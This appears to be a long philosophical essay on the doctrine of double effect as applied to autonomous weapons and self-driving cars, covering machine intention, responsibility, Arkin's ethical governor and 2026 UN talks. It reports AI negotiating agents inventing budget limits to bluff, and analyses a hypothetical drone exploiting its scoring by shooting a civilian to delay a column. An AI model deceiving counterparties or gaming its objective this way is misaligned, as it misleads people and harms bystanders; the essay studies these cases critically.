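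Even if we only want the machine to make acceptable choices, it needs to handle unfamiliar cases, because a rulebook may not cover them. Chai and Railton agree that applying moral principles takes skills that nobody can fully write down as rules. But they think AI agents might learn some of these skills through practice, as children do. If so, training could provide much of the perception and reasoning that Eggert describes, and the desire to do right would be the hardest part to supply.

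A machine without this desire could still satisfy the doctrine, because the doctrine does not require it of the pilot who fears a court martial either. Eggert's argument better supports not giving the machine the decision at all. She compares the machine to a psychopath, whom we would not appoint as a criminal judge. Some people also lack moral receptiveness, but she argues that we shouldn't trust them with such decisions either.

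She does not treat this as a ban on automation. Moral receptiveness may be decisive when sentencing a criminal but irrelevant when sorting recycling, and she leaves open where else it matters. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

### If intentions don't affect permissibility

Scanlon and Thomson deny that a pilot's intentions affect what he may do. If they are right, it may seem that a machine loses nothing by having no intentions:

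1. If intentions do not affect permissibility, whether a strike is permissible depends on other facts, such as the target, the expected deaths and the alternatives.
2. A machine without intentions can respond to those facts as well as an agent with intentions can.
3. Therefore, if intentions do not affect permissibility, a machine loses nothing by lacking them when it has to choose permissible strikes.

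Premise 2 is doubtful. Bratman argues that plans let people achieve complex goals they could not otherwise reach, and some of those goals involve avoiding harm. Suppose a drone has to hold its fire for ten minutes while an ambulance crosses a bridge. Without a lasting commitment to wait, it might fire after five minutes because its camera image changed. An intention to wait could help the drone do what is permissible, even if the intention isn't what makes waiting right.

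Knowing the intention behind an act also helps other people decide what to do next. Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that destroys a munitions factory and kills civilians nearby. The deaths may have been a proportionate side effect of attacking the factory, or someone may have hacked the weapon to kill civilians, in which case the factory's destruction was the side effect. The commander needs to know which it was before launching the weapon again, even if Scanlon and Thomson are right.

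Even a repaired version of the argument would not show that the machine satisfies the doctrine, because the argument assumes that intentions don't affect permissibility. On the usual reading of the doctrine, they do. A critic of the doctrine can accept a machine that makes acceptable choices, but a defender needs a different argument.

### Passing because there is nothing to find

A program without intentions could pass a ban on intended harm, but it would deserve no more credit for obeying the doctrine than a falling boulder would. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, a machine with no intentions meets condition F3b whatever it does, because the checker cannot derive a bad intention.

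Eggert describes a related problem, which she calls "Perverting Permissibility". Suppose pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong partly because of what using someone as a means involves for the agent. If a robot lacks whatever makes this wrong for a human, the push might be permissible for the robot. It would be strange if handing a wrongful killing to a machine could make it acceptable. People do seem to judge robots differently. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which moral judgments changed when a robot replaced the human in a dilemma, but this doesn't show whether the push is permissible.

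Some versions of the doctrine are harder than others to apply to a system without clear intentions. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss argues that the doctrine should require only that the agent not intend the bad effect, and that a theory of intention should settle whether intending an end includes intending the means. This division suits human agents, but if a machine has no intentions at all, it meets the condition whatever it does.

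One remedy is to require an intention to produce something good, as F3a and the model in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) do. A machine without intentions then fails the test instead of passing it. This may be too strict. An automatic brake that bruises a passenger to save a cyclist's life would fail if it had no intentions, although almost everyone would want it to work. Dennis's model lists the intended consequences of each action, so programmers could avoid this problem by including the cyclist's safety in the list. But that entry might describe only the programmer's purpose, not how the brake works.

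Eggert suggests focusing on the victims instead, for example with a rule that autonomous weapons must never kill civilians. A machine can follow this rule without having intentions, but the rule also forbids the tactical bomber's raid, which the doctrine was supposed to allow.

A causal means condition such as F4 is more selective. Because the rescue depends on the man, the condition forbids a robot to push him, whatever the robot intends. It can still be stricter than the doctrine. Suppose bombing a factory kills ten neighbours. Destroying the factory shortens the war and saves 30 lives. The deaths also frighten the enemy, which shortens the war further and saves another 20. F4 forbids the raid because the deaths lead to something good, even if the pilot's plan doesn't rely on the fear.

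A program could avoid this by ignoring any benefit that depends on the harm. It would then compare 30 lives saved with ten lost, and might allow the raid. If a raid on a school saved 50 lives purely through fear, the program would count no benefit and forbid it. It would also forbid the footbridge push, because all five rescues depend on the man's body. If the program also ignored these benefits when ranking its options, it would never prefer an option because of what the victims' deaths could achieve.

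This rule gives the same verdict on the factory as Scanlon does. It doesn't depend on intentions, so a machine can't pass simply by lacking them. But applying it still requires a reliable way to tell which benefits depend on the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test doesn't provide one, because it permits Foot's cavers to use their dynamite.

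## Whose intention counts when a machine does the harm?

A machine without intentions can follow a rule that ignores every benefit of harming people. But the people who build and deploy the machine do have intentions, so a defender of the doctrine could apply it to them instead. This is difficult because several people usually contribute to one harmful act, and perhaps none of them planned it.

### One wound and four plans

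Suppose an army uses drones to delay enemy supply columns. An engineer at the manufacturer set the software to maximize a score that gains one point for each minute a column is delayed and loses 100 points for each civilian the drone kills. She left out injuries because she thought they would be rare accidents. In tests the drone wounded about two civilians per hundred missions, and the company blamed stray fragments. An operator then sends a drone to delay a column on a particular road.

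Bombing the road would delay the column by 20 minutes. But in the drone's training simulations, soldiers always stopped to treat wounded civilians, so its software predicts a 45-minute delay if the drone shoots a farmer in the leg. The drone shoots him, and the column stops.

| | Aim | Harm foreseen | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A drone that delays columns | Some civilians will suffer injuries | A kind of harm |
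| Company | A weapon that works and sells | Two injuries per hundred missions | A rate |
| Operator | A delay to this column tonight | Someone near this road may get hurt | A time and place |
| Drone | A delay, by way of the farmer's wound | A wound that stops the column for 45 minutes | A victim, a method and a result |

All three human parties pass Bennett's test because they would have gone ahead even if they had expected no injuries, so each can truthfully call the harm a side effect. But the drone's plan uses the wound as a means. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the drone also intends the wound, because it would have had no reason to shoot if the farmer had been certain to lie wounded by the road anyway.

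The drone's case resembles that of the tactical bomber whose victims' deaths happen to frighten the enemy into surrendering, except that the drone selected the shot because of its effect on the column. If a soldier had shot the farmer for the same reason, the doctrine would condemn the soldier, and the officer who sent him might be innocent. The drone has the same plan as the soldier, but it may not be capable of wrongdoing.

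### The engineer, the operator and the group

The engineer's intention is an obvious candidate, since her scoring did not penalize the drone for wounding people. But she never thought of using wounded people to stop traffic. Suppose she later learns from the test records that the drone does this. If she keeps the behavior because it makes the drone more effective, wounding civilians becomes part of her own plan and she violates the means condition. If she leaves it in only because removing it would take six months, she still foresees the wounds without intending them, but she would need a very good reason not to delay the release.

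The operator is closer to the harm, and he knew that someone might get hurt. He also left the drone to choose how to delay the column. The argument that he therefore intended whatever method it chose seems too strong, because a passenger who tells a taxi driver to hurry does not intend the driver to run somebody over.

One could claim more modestly that the operator needed to justify leaving the gap open. If he could have restricted the drone to bombing the road, the minimization requirement probably obliged him to do so, even if the delay would have been shorter. A defender of the doctrine could go further and say that anyone who delegates the choice of means must rule out harmful ones. This rule would protect the farmer without pretending that the operator intended to wound him. But under it the operator is at fault for what he failed to exclude, which is not what the means condition was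 originally about.

The intention may belong to the group, but only if the group has some way of adopting a plan together, as a board of directors does. The company had the injury records, the engineer knew that the score ignored injuries, and the operator knew that farmers worked beside the road. Together they knew enough to suspect the trick, but combining their knowledge does not create an aim that none of them has. An army and its supplier may have no procedure for agreeing on one.

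Eggert adds that comparing autonomous systems to institutions may understate how much a system's decisions are its own. For example, only the drone contains the complete plan to use the farmer.

### Agency without duties

Attributing the plan to the drone creates another difficulty, which Eggert calls "Agency Without Duties", because a drone can choose a victim without having any duties. We usually expect an agent who can act independently to respect other people's rights. Young children and animals can't do this, which is partly why we don't regard them as fully autonomous.

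This matters to the farmer because, on a common view, his right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm him. Someone violates the right by breaching the duty. If the drone has no duties and no person breached one, it seems nobody violated his rights.

One response is that the farmer had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this inadequate because the farmer posed no threat and had done nothing to lose his right not to be harmed. She thinks that harming such a person should have moral consequences, such as a duty to compensate him. A defender of the bad-luck view could object that she assumes the farmer was wronged, which is the point in dispute. Still, the farmer was harmed because his injuries would be useful, which is not true of someone struck by lightning.

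Another response comes from Thomson's *The Realm of Rights*, which allows that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. The farmer would then have a claim to compensation even if nobody was at fault. McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be subject to a moral constraint, so neither can violate a right. Eggert suspects that Thomson's approach would require a new category of agent, one that can violate duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them.

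Even if Thomson is right, her approach does not support the doctrine's claim that using the farmer to stop the column is worse than hitting him by accident. If a boulder can violate the farmer's rights by rolling over him, a drone can violate them with either a stray fragment or a deliberate shot. The approach can explain why he has a complaint in both cases, but not why the deliberate shot is worse.

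### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Programmers can't predict everything a learning system will do, and if they warned the army about the risk, the army accepted it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of their adult children. The commanding officer chose to use the weapon, but the more freely it selects targets, the less his orders determine whom it kills. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

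Sparrow's argument is weaker in the farmer's case, because the company could have checked how the drone caused injuries and the engineer could have subtracted points for them. The argument is stronger for a system whose behaviour careful testing could not have revealed.

Responsibility also covers more than punishment. Eggert points out that people can owe compensation without being culpable, because they caused the harm, benefited from it, or agreed beforehand to answer for whatever the system did. The army could therefore owe the farmer money even if no one deserves to go to prison.

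Closing the gap might also increase casualties. Suppose autonomous drones would wound ten innocent people in a campaign and human pilots would wound thirty. Insisting on pilots would give every victim someone to blame, but it would also add twenty victims. Eggert accepts that being able to put wrongs right has value of its own, but she thinks preventing them should matter more.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, a term used in the debate on autonomous weapons. They adapted the conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza, two of Quinn's critics.

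- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** the outcome must lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The drone fails both. The operator had a strong moral reason not to use a farmer as bait, but nothing in the software responded to that reason. The engineer understood the score but did not foresee what it would lead to, and the operator did not understand the score.

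A better-trained operator could satisfy the tracing condition and still only foresee the harm, so meeting it makes someone responsible for the wound but does not show that anyone intended it. The tracking condition is more useful for the doctrine. If the drone had responded to the operator's objection to using people as a means, its plan would not have relied on the wound, and its reasons for acting would have been much closer to his.

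### How lawyers attribute intent

Courts also have to decide what to do when a system acts with apparent purpose but no person intended the result. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct. For example, an American court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had signed as a joke, because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Courts also sometimes assign intent to an organisation, which has no mind.

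The two scholars reject legal personhood for AI systems but accept that a court may treat a system's conduct as intentional for some limited purpose. That would depend on how independently the system acted, whether it kept pursuing its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour was to explain, and how risky the setting was. The legal consequences would fall on people and companies, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does at work.

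To support this view, they ran two experiments with AI agents. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a web server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing files, and it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so the results call for some caution. If the second result holds up, a company that lets an agent negotiate should expect it to bluff.

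In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would look for a guilty mind behind the decision to deploy the machine, not in the machine itself. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they don't foresee the exact harm. If the drone company knew that its software found unexpected ways to raise its score and released it without safeguards, a court might find the company's managers reckless. Courts may also treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it, so declining to investigate the injuries would not necessarily protect the company.

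Recklessness fits the doctrine well enough, because it concerns a risk that someone foresaw and had no good reason to take. The legal use of "intent" fits less well, because American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, can treat a result as intended if the person knew it was substantially certain. Like oblique intent, this standard does not distinguish between the two bombers.

Gervais and Nay also accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial, because the label serves different purposes in each. This is sensible for a court deciding who pays, but using a label that varies this way to explain why the shot was wrong would raise the same worry about circularity as Knobe's chairman case.

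### When people judge a robot

Malle and colleagues (2015) tested whether people hold a robot to the same standards as a human. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people read about a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine. A train with no brakes is about to crash and kill the four miners on board. The repairman or robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, report these results:

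| Decision | Share who judged it wrong | Average blame, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Repairman does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People were more willing to let the robot than the repairman sacrifice the miner, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that a larger set of over 80 experiments led researchers to conclude that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

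If that were the whole explanation, people should judge the robot the same way whether the miner's death is a means or a side effect. Scheutz and Malle repeated the experiment with 199 people and a story in which hitting the miner slows the train, as in Ned's case. In this version, 33% judged the robot wrong to divert the train and 39% judged the repairman wrong, a difference too small to be reliable. So the robot may have lost most of its advantage over the repairman once it used the miner as a means.

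This comparison is suggestive but not a clean test of the doctrine, because the new story also put more emphasis on saving the four miners. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that readers of the 2015 story could have taken the death as either a side effect or a means, and may have interpreted it differently when the agent was a robot.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, used an improved version in which a long side track slows the train, so the death is clearly a side effect. Participants in both Japan and the United States again blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) describes the same pattern in other follow-up studies, which often found that people blamed robots and humans similarly for acting. The robot's appearance also mattered, as only mechanical-looking robots were blamed more for doing nothing than for diverting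 the train.

Other results complicate the idea that people want robots to save the most lives. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites work by Komatsu in which judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which people preferred a robot to rescue one innocent accident victim rather than two people who had caused the accident. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises responses to a military story in which a strike would endanger a child. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

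Most participants were willing to blame the robot itself, but some refused to judge it, saying that it had no moral compass or that the blame belonged to the people who programmed it. Komatsu and colleagues found that 16% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot refused, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies.

That willingness could affect how they judge the engineer and the operator. In experiments reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If people react to the drone in the same way, calling the shot the drone's own decision could make the company and the operator look less guilty, even though the description doesn't change what they knew or could have prevented.

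## What does the doctrine require of autonomous weapons?

However readily people blame the drone, the law of war places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Its rules for protecting civilians resemble the doctrine of double effect. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the proportionality rule, has a counterpart to each of three requirements in the doctrine:

| The doctrine | The treaty |
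|---|---|
| Do not intend harm to innocent people, as an end or as a means | Do not attack civilians, or use violence mainly to terrorise them (Article 51) |
| Cause a foreseen harm only if the good is weighty enough | Do not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Article 51) |
| Look for less harmful options | Do everything feasible to verify targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm (Article 57) |

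The treaty and the doctrine do not match exactly, because the treaty mostly concerns what an attack is directed at, while the doctrine concerns why the attacker carries it out. McMahan's terror bomber, who attacks a military facility only in order to destroy the hospital beside it, still directs his attack at a military objective, so he might not break the rule against attacking civilians. The rule against terror could apply to him, but a court would need evidence of his purpose.

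Most governments and campaigners define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. This definition covers systems that armies and navies have used for decades, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles (Wood, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, 2025). It also covers newer drones that hunt for tanks or soldiers. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A commander can therefore intend to destroy enemy tanks without intending to destroy any particular one.

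### Double intention

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that soldiers can satisfy the usual form of the doctrine too easily. A soldier who aims only at the enemy can truthfully say that he doesn't intend any civilian deaths, even if he makes no effort to prevent them. Walzer therefore held that the soldier must aim both to hit the military target and to reduce the harm he foresees to civilians, accepting some risk to himself to do so. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, lists this duty of "due care" as a separate condition alongside proportionality and the ban on using harm as a means.

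One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards had to clear cellars in French villages by throwing in bombs. Because families might be hiding there as well as German soldiers, he shouted a warning first, which gave any Germans a chance to shoot him. Walzer thought soldiers had to accept some risk to protect civilians, but could forgo precautions that would doom the mission or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

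A robot could do better than Richards by going down into the cellar, calling out in French and German, and waiting to see who was there. Because a robot is expendable, double intention seems to require more care from an army with robots than from one without them. A frightened soldier who shoots at a shape in a doorway can say that he might have died if he had waited, but nobody can offer that excuse for a robot.

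Soldiers may still be at risk, though, if a patrol relies on the robot for protection and the robot waits too long. Walzer's limits then apply much as they did before, because the army is again risking soldiers' lives to protect civilians. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons partly on the basis of how they redistribute risk. They think the distribution of risk matters more than whether someone is responsible for every death.

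Accepting risk is also evidence that a soldier means to protect civilians. A robot's exposure to destruction isn't evidence of that intention, but an army's willingness to lose robots might be. Critics could answer that someone who kills should have "skin in the game", because only a person whose own life is at stake can appreciate what he is taking. Leveringhaus replies that modern war already fails this test. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. The problem therefore isn't unique to machines, but Walzer's principle also casts doubt on bombing from that height if flying lower would have protected civilians. An army could send an autonomous aircraft lower without risking a pilot.

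### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to build the laws of war into a robot's software. In the late 2000s he designed an "ethical governor", which he named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It checks any lethal action that the rest of the robot's software proposes, before the weapon can fire:

1. The governor blocks the weapon by default.
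2. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If the action would break any of them, the weapon stays blocked.
4. It checks that the robot's orders require it to attack this kind of target. If they don't, the weapon stays blocked.
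5. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and firing positions, and looks for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target. If even this would cause too much harm for a target of that importance, the weapon stays blocked.
6. Otherwise, it allows the robot to fire.

Arkin's group tested the design in a simulation based on a real incident in Afghanistan, in which an American drone had filmed Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor prevented an attack because its rules protected cemeteries.

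The third step checks that the act is not of a forbidden kind, and the fifth covers proportionality and part of the minimization requirement. This improves on Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's encoding in one respect, since their four conditions never compare an action with its alternatives. But the governor does not examine intentions or test whether a harm is a means.

In many cases the list of prohibited targets makes up for this. The drone that shot a farmer to delay a supply column would have failed the third step, because the farmer was a civilian. Suppose instead that the drone can delay the column by bombing either of two fuel depots, and it chooses the one beside a village because injured families fleeing the fire will block the road. That depot is a lawful target. If the expected harm is below the limit and bombing the other depot would not delay the column long enough, the governor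 will allow the attack, even though the plan uses the families' injuries as a means of delaying the column.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin only wanted robots to behave better than the average human soldier, and that he relied mainly on a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq war. Soldiers had admitted to war crimes, reported seeing others commit them, and often did not know what counted as one. This evidence shows that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but not that a robot would improve on it. The governor can only be as reliable as the statements in its second step. Researchers can tell the robot where the cemetery is in a simulation, but it would have to recognise one on a battlefield.

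### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that people must make decisions about life and death for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all. Their objection applies even to a governor that never makes a mistake.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes at length a passage that compares an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. The soldier fights in a just war, attacks only enemy soldiers and never uses disproportionate force. But he does this because he likes following orders, and the suffering he causes gives him no reason to hold back. According to the passage, if it would be wrong for an army to send such a man to kill people, it is wrong to send a machine for the same reason.

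One objection is that this argument would also rule out self-driving cars, since a car may have to choose whom to hit and cannot do so for moral reasons either. Purves and his colleagues reply that people build these cars to make travel safer but build weapons to kill, and that a car will rarely face a lethal decision, while a weapon may face one constantly. They are prepared to apply the argument to cars as well if these replies fail, because they think any machine that makes such decisions should have to meet a very high standard.

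Dombrovszki rejects both replies. He thinks autonomous weapons can also be used for a good purpose in a just war, to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. When comparing how often weapons and cars make lethal decisions, he would count only accidental killings of civilians, since soldiers are legitimate targets. The difference then looks much smaller, and Purves and his colleagues do not say how many lethal decisions are too many.

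This way of counting assumes what Dombrovszki needs to prove. The sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets, and the example is meant to show that something is still wrong. Dombrovszki's argument about the chain of command is better. He suggests that it may be enough for commanders to have the right intention when they give their orders, because armies hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do. Armies would also want a machine without moral feelings because it follows instructions.

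Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the awkward consequence that their objection applies to a landmine that can recognise soldiers and spare civilians, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it, since only the first selects its victims. They would still allow that the selective mine might be better overall.

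The doctrine of double effect does not fully support their argument. Neither the sociopath nor the pilot who spares a school only because he fears a court martial has a forbidden aim, so both pass the means condition. The sociopath may do worse by Walzer's standard, which requires soldiers to actively try to protect civilians, although he could obey an order to take every precaution.

Leveringhaus offers a more modest objection. A soldier can refuse to fire, even at an enemy he is allowed to kill, out of pity or mercy. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a person as a target, nobody can decide to spare them in this way. He thinks this is a real loss, which the weapon's expected benefits would have to outweigh.

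Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that objections of this kind compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers are tired and afraid, and psychologists have documented how badly stress and bias distort judgment. Heller also thinks anger and stress do much more harm in combat than compassion does good. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers do.

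He also denies that these weapons decide whom to kill. They carry out rules that people gave them, so the decision to kill belongs to the people who chose the rules. This is a good reply to the claim that no human has made a moral decision, but it is less helpful if something goes wrong with an individual target. Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's choice to attack enemy soldiers from the machine's selection of one soldier over another. He thinks the second choice need not be troubling, since an artillery shell also kills whichever soldiers happen to be nearby. But when the machine selects a civilian, the programmer never decided to kill civilians.

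### The cleaner with the mop

Critics such as Human Rights Watch have argued that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. If they are right, using one might be an indiscriminate attack, which the treaty forbids.

Wood replies that the rule on distinction governs how weapons are used rather than the weapons themselves. A missile that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful next to a building site. He thinks critics exaggerate what the law requires a weapon to recognize. It does not have to detect an enemy's unexpressed wish to surrender, because soldiers must show that they are surrendering, for example by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. In civil wars, where fighters may not wear uniforms, the weapon could hold its fire until someone attacks. A weapon following this rule would not fire on a lookout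 who directs mortar fire by phone, but Wood says the law already requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and an office building stands next door. He supposes that destroying the headquarters would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill all the soldiers, but the commander expects it to shoot three to five civilians by mistake, because it can misidentify a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol.

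Wood thinks the law requires the commander to use the drone instead of the bomb, since the drone would kill fewer civilians. The drone does aim at the cleaner who is holding the mop, while the bomb kills civilians because they are in the area it hits. Wood does not think this difference makes the drone worse, because in both cases the commander is attacking the headquarters and knows that some civilians will die.

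The cleaner does not fit neatly into either of the doctrine's usual categories:

| Victim | Is the attack aimed at this person? | Does anyone want a civilian to die? | What could prevent the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian killed to spread terror | Yes | Yes | Not making the attack |
| An office worker killed by the blast next door | No | No | A smaller bomb, or an attack at night |
| A cleaner whose mop looks like a rifle | Yes | No | Better recognition, or a second look |

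The cleaner's death is not a side effect of shooting somebody else, but it also differs from the terror bomber's killings, because the drone's plan called for shooting an armed soldier. Louis similarly killed his uncle without recognising him. We would usually excuse a human soldier who made a reasonable mistake of this kind, but we would not say that the cleaner was a permissible target.

Often the commander does not foresee such a death either. Leveringhaus notes that just war theorists have paid much less attention to harm that is both unintended and unforeseen than to foreseen side effects. The doctrine offers little guidance on unforeseen harm, since nobody can weigh a harm they do not expect. The important questions are whether the commander should have expected it and whether he was reckless to use the weapon without finding out.

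In Wood's example, the commander expects mistakes, although he cannot say who will die. For him, these deaths are foreseen side effects of sending the drone, even though the drone will aim at the victims. He would be just as happy to send a drone that made no mistakes. He must therefore count the three to five deaths when he decides whether the attack is proportionate, but Wood seems right that they do not mean he is targeting civilians. The commander does, however, have a different duty to the cleaner than to the office worker. He can protect the office worker by choosing a smaller explosion, but to protect the cleaner he has to improve how the drone verifies its targets, which the treaty requires separately.

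Wood's reasoning would go too far if it applied no matter how many mistakes the drone made. Suppose the drone kills four soldiers and 19 civilians whom it misidentifies as soldiers. The commander still doesn't want any civilians to die, and 19 is still below the limit of 20. If we describe the target as "the headquarters", we can say he directed the weapon at a military objective. Yet a weapon that mostly shoots civilians hardly distinguishes them from soldiers. The treaty's ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective could rule this drone out, but only if we consider whom it shoots as well as which building it enters.

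Wood also argues that the drone is not an agent and merely "executes processes", so any violation must lie in a human choice. But if we judged the case of the drone that shot the farmer only by the operator's intention, we would call the wound accidental, even though the shot had no military target.

Both problems become worse when nobody knows how a weapon will behave. In Wood's example, the commander has a reliable estimate of the drone's mistakes, and Wood accepts that less predictable weapons should have fewer permissible uses. Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons are currently so unpredictable that using them is reckless except in a few cases, such as in very remote places. He worries that an autonomous submarine could mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, or that a robot could learn from one child throwing a rock that all children are threats.

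The two are partly discussing different machines. A missile that homes in on radar signals may be predictable enough for Wood's argument, while a robot that keeps learning during a war may not be. An army would need to measure each weapon's error rate in conditions like those the weapon will face, because an estimate from a training ground may not hold in a crowded city.

### The rules in 2026

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

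In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

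The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise instead of the negotiations they wanted. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

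The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The doctrine strongly supports the first ban, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether its side effects are proportionate or take sensible steps to reduce them. Its support for the second is weaker, because most people who apply the doctrine to war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers intentionally. A supporter of that ban would have to rely on the danger of mistaking civilians for soldiers, or on an argument like the one that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

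American policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and reissued in January 2023, includes neither ban. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. It also requires designers to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", a term that covers both hitting people nobody meant to target and causing unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The directive therefore puts the cleaner and the office worker in the same category.

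## What does the doctrine say when a self-driving car must hit someone?

Unlike a weapon, a self-driving car has no targets, and its builders don't want it to hit people. The harm in an unavoidable crash is therefore almost always a side effect. Whether the doctrine permits that harm depends mainly on proportionality and minimization, though some lawyers would protect bystanders more strictly than those conditions do.

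### Four collisions

Consider four crashes:

1. A pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The car brakes in its lane and hits her.
2. Five people are in the road. The car swerves and hits one person on the pavement.
3. The car's brakes have failed and it is heading for five people. It steers into a heavy man so that his body slows it down.
4. A school bus comes round a bend on a narrow cliff road. The car drives over the edge to spare the bus, and its passenger dies. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed a case of this kind in 2016.

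To classify them, we can ask whether each manoeuvre would work equally well if the victim were not there.

| Collision | Would it work without the victim? | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane | Yes, the car would simply stop | Side effect |
| Swerving from five to one | Yes, the five would still be safe | Side effect |
| Steering into the heavy man | No, the car would reach the five | Means |
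| Leaving the cliff road | Yes, an empty car would clear the road too | Side effect |

The swerve has the same structure as the switch case, so the doctrine can permit it if saving five people justifies killing one and the car has no gentler option. The doctrine can also allow the car to sacrifice its passenger in the cliff case, because his body does not protect the bus the way a soldier's body shields his comrades when he throws himself on a grenade. The doctrine does not settle whether the passenger should have agreed to this beforehand. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, thinks a contract to that effect might be legal if the passenger fully understood it, but doubts that anyone would sign.

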